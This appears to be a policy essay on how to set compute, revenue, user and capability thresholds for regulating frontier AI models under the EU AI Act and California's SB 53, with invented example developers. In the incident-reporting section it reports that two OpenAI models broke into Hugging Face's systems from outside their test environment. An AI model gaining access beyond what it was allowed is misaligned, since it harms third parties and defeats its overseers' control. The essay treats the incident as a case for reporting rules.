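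The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and first met shortly before enforcement began in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. Six months later, the provider can request a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to report a model above the threshold, the duties apply from the moment the model qualified, and the provider may be fined.

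Designation suits closed models better than open ones. The Commission may not notice a capable model until after its release, when the developer of a closed model can still add safeguards but the developer of an open model can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The Commission also probably can't designate a specialised biological model, because its power covers only general-purpose models and a model limited to genetic code doesn't seem to qualify.

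#### Enforcement by late 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, dated 24 November. The newsletter mentions no designation, successful rebuttal or change to the threshold, but it is only a fortnightly bulletin, and a rebuttal could happen without publicity. The Act does, though, require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection.

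The procedure relies heavily on what providers report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' compute figures and test results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes that providers also decide for themselves which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires them to disclose these as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make them visible without dictating them. This would be particularly useful for rebuttals, since a company that wants to show that its model is weak could stop testing early.

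### Updating the threshold

The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold, add benchmarks and amend the criteria for designation without new legislation, although the Parliament or the member governments can block any of these changes. It had not changed the threshold by the end of July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the Act with that month's amendments, still gives 10^25 FLOP.

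If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 1.5 × 10^23 in December 2026. That is a reason to lower the Act's compute threshold, but the Act's reference to the most advanced models is a reason to raise it. An official who has to satisfy both considerations may find it easiest to leave the threshold unchanged.

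California gives its regulators less power. A state department recommends changes to SB 53's definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. Suppose the department found in January 2027 that a dangerous ability took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and recommended that figure as the threshold. If the legislature passed the change in September and it took effect in January 2028, the new threshold would already be out of date, because developers could by then reach the same ability with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

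Arnold and Bernardo give three good reasons to be cautious about giving an agency more power: companies may be unable to plan if the rules keep changing, the agency may extend a law far beyond its purpose, and its staff may lack the necessary expertise. They recommend reviews on a fixed schedule, enough money and outside advice for the agency, and a clause stating the law's purpose. A law on extreme risks could, for example, require that any update cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named harm, so that the agency couldn't use the law to regulate ordinary chatbots.

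Giving a California agency limited powers seems better than either extreme. The legislature could let the department move the threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with several months' notice, and reserve larger changes for itself. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have had a state agency update the bill's compute thresholds by regulation, by January 2027 and every year after that.

### Proposals for combining criteria

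#### The California expert report

In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compared the four families of threshold.

| Family | In its favour | Against it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as headcount or revenue | Can protect startups | Misses small developers with influential models and catches large firms in other industries | Generally undesirable |
| Cost, such as training compute | Known early, with fairly authoritative ways to count it | Predicts risk poorly and needs frequent updates | Don't use alone; best as an initial filter |
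| Model, such as results of risk tests | Relates directly to misuse | Experts don't agree on which tests to trust | Promising |
| Impact, such as commercial users | Relates directly to harm from wide use | Developers may not have the data, especially for open models | Promising |

The report suggests that companies' own safety frameworks, which already set levels of dangerous ability, could help experts agree on tests. It also recommends letting lawmakers replace a measure altogether as well as change its value. The EU's power to add benchmarks partly meets this aim.

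SB 53, enacted three months later, follows the report only in part. Its upper tier doesn't use compute alone, but it adds revenue, the kind of measure the report supports least. Adding revenue makes sense as a way to protect small companies, and the report accepts such measures for that purpose. But it doesn't bring in the dangerous models that compute misses.

#### Stanford's two tiers

Stanford CRFM proposed a different combination in December 2023, during the last days of the AI Act negotiations. Every commercial or well-resourced developer would have to register its foundation models and publish a report on each one. Once a model had a significant effect on society, its developer would also have to secure the weights, have testers attack the model, give approved outside auditors access, report harms, and follow rules on data quality and energy use.

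The proposal was a compromise between the EU's institutions, and Stanford CRFM did not present it as ideal regulation. Its lower tier is well designed, because disclosure is cheap and all the negotiating parties accepted some form of it. The upper tier ties too many duties to one trigger, the model's impact. Impact is a good reason to require reports of harm, but it becomes known too late to be the trigger for security and testing duties.

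#### A definition maintained by a federal body

In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation called on Congress to have CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities. CAISI would consult companies and update the definition regularly. The Center argues that fixed compute thresholds impose a "compliance tax" on harmless models while missing capable ones that developers derive from larger models, for example by distilling them or removing unneeded parts.

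A testing body is better placed than a legislature to decide what level of hacking ability is dangerous, but CAISI would still need a filter to decide which models to test. The Center for Data Innovation also wants the category to stay relatively small, which may conflict with a definition based on danger because the number of dangerous models could grow quickly. If 200 developers can each build a model that helps with a serious attack, raising the threshold to cover only ten of those models would reduce the regulator's work but would not make the other 190 safer.

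### Four rules and five developers

The five developers below are invented. Each released one model that it trained itself. A model meets the capability test if it substantially helps someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

| Developer and model | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | 45 million monthly users | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed laboratory: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $8 billion revenue, 300 million users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
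| Efficient developer: closed frontier model, 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $60 million revenue, two million users | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Open-weight startup: 4 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million revenue, five million known users | Yes | No | Probably not | No, narrowly |
| Companion app: 2 × 10^24 FLOP, $400 million revenue, 50 million users | No | No | Yes | No |
| Small biology group: open model, 5 × 10^23 FLOP, no revenue, 3,000 known users | No | No | No | Yes |

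Only the large laboratory meets all four rules. The combination of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million covers no other developer, so it misses the other two dangerous models. The 10^25 FLOP threshold covers the efficient developer but also the open-weight startup, which in the EU could try to rebut the presumption. Of these measures, only user numbers identify the companion app.

The capability test correctly identifies which models have dangerous abilities here, but only because somebody ran it on every model. If a law required the test only above 10^25 FLOP, the biology group would go untested. A separate filter based on training data would cover that group, for instance by requiring a test of any model trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses.

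A law that covered anyone who met at least one criterion would include all five developers, but giving them all the same duties would be wasteful. The companion app's developer would have to pay for tests of whether its model can design viruses, and the biology group would have to study emotional dependence among people who use its model to analyse DNA. It makes more sense to choose a separate trigger for each duty.

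### Which duty fits which trigger

The table proposes a trigger for each duty and applies it to the same five developers.

| Duty | Trigger | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Basic disclosure | Releasing a foundation model, with exemptions for very small developers of harmless models | All five |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | High compute or hazardous training data | All except the companion app |
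| Monitoring | Wide use | Large laboratory and companion app |
| Incident reports | A serious incident | Any of the five |
| Security of weights | Dangerous capability, measured or forecast, while the weights are private | Large laboratory and efficient developer; biology group until release |
| Independent audit | High compute or dangerous capability, plus the means to pay | Large laboratory |

#### Basic disclosure

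Disclosure can have a broad trigger because it places little burden on developers. Regulators also need it to use the other triggers, since they can't apply a compute filter without compute figures or look for popular models without knowing where developers distribute them. Stanford CRFM included compute and distribution channels in its basic report, along with the model's data sources, test results, known risks and permitted uses.

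The main objection is that thousands of reports would create work and few people would read them. Stanford CRFM would exempt students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups, which removes much of the problem. The exemption shouldn't extend to models trained on hazardous biological data. Otherwise, a university could publish the biology model in the table without reporting it. Arnold and Bernardo would also let developers avoid duplicate paperwork for similar models. A company with ten versions of one model could file a single report that lists the differences.

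#### Testing before an irreversible release

The duty to test should depend on how dangerous a model might be, regardless of whether it is open or closed. Openness should determine when the developer has to finish testing. The developer of a closed model can release it to 100 customers and continue testing, but the developer of an open model should complete the tests before publishing the weights.

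The tests should also reflect what people can do with the model after release. For an open model, that includes removing its safeguards and training it further. The open-weight startup's model passed narrowly, so a modest amount of extra training on hacking problems might push it over the threshold. Testers should therefore try such training themselves and require a margin of safety.

Arnold and Bernardo would set a higher bar for regulating open models. They think current open models do more good than harm, and suggest a general exemption that a government could override by showing that such models materially increase a specific risk and that milder measures wouldn't be enough. That standard is sensible for a ban on publication but too demanding for testing, which is one of the milder measures and produces the evidence the government would need. The attacks that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox's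 published fixes may already show a material increase in the risk of hacking, which would meet the first part of the standard.

Testing could be very expensive for the biology group. The group has no revenue and the public gains most from the result, so a government institute could do the testing for free. A deadline of, say, 60 days would prevent the institute from blocking publication by delaying.

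#### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring costs more as a service grows, but it can also prevent more harm. The duty to monitor should fall on the company that runs the model, since only that company can see how people use it. The large laboratory should look for attempts at serious crime as well as common faults. The companion app's operator has more reason to look for users who are becoming isolated or dependent. A company that hosts somebody else's open model for millions of users should have the same duty to monitor.

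The duty to report incidents shouldn't depend on user numbers. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from outside their test environment, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. No customers were involved, so a user threshold would have been irrelevant. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. A clear rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, including during training or internal use.

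*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that reporting start with a narrow list of harms, so that minor complaints don't hide serious ones. Handling reports is also expensive. The paper cites an estimate that mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. It also recommends voluntary reports from users alongside mandatory ones from developers. User reports would be especially valuable for open models, whose developers have no logs to check.

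The report also raises the possibility of excusing developers from some mandatory reporting if they have tested a model well and published a summary. Excusing them from reporting serious incidents would be a mistake. When a well-tested model causes one, the regulator needs to know, because the tests may have missed something in other models too.

#### Security of weights

Security matters most when a model is dangerous and its weights are not public, because a thief who copies the weights can bypass any customer vetting and safeguards the developer has put in place. The duty to secure the weights has to begin during training, so planned compute and forecasts of capability should trigger it provisionally.

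Revenue is a poor trigger for this duty because the efficient developer's model is as useful to a thief as the large laboratory's and may be easier to steal. Strong security would be expensive for a company with $60 million in revenue, but it could rent servers from a cloud provider that already has the necessary protection. A company that can't afford even that probably shouldn't hold such a model.

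The harm from a theft also depends on the developer's plans. If an open developer intends to publish a model next week, a thief gets it only a week early. If the developer is holding the model back for three months so that software companies can fix their products, a theft could take away most of that time. The level of security required should reflect this difference, and the duty to protect the weights should end when the developer publishes them.

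#### Audits

An independent audit has a high fixed cost, so it makes sense to require one only of developers that have both a potentially dangerous model and the means to pay. Stanford CRFM expected its upper tier to cost little compared with building and running a high-impact model. That is plausible for the largest developers but not for efficient ones. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a $2 million audit would add about 1% to the cost of the large laboratory's $210 million training run and nearly 5% to that of the efficient developer's $42 million run.

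Requiring both conditions would leave some dangerous models unaudited. This gap is more acceptable for audits than for testing or security, because a smaller developer would still have to test and secure its models. An audit mainly checks whether a company did what it said it would. It can also examine the decisions that concern Martino Lena, such as why the company stopped testing when it did.

The test of means should count research spending as well as revenue, so that a laboratory with rich investors and few customers can't avoid an audit. The regulator could check a few important points at the efficient developer itself, starting with the dangerous-capability tests and the security of the weights, and require a full audit once the company's revenue or research budget passed the threshold.
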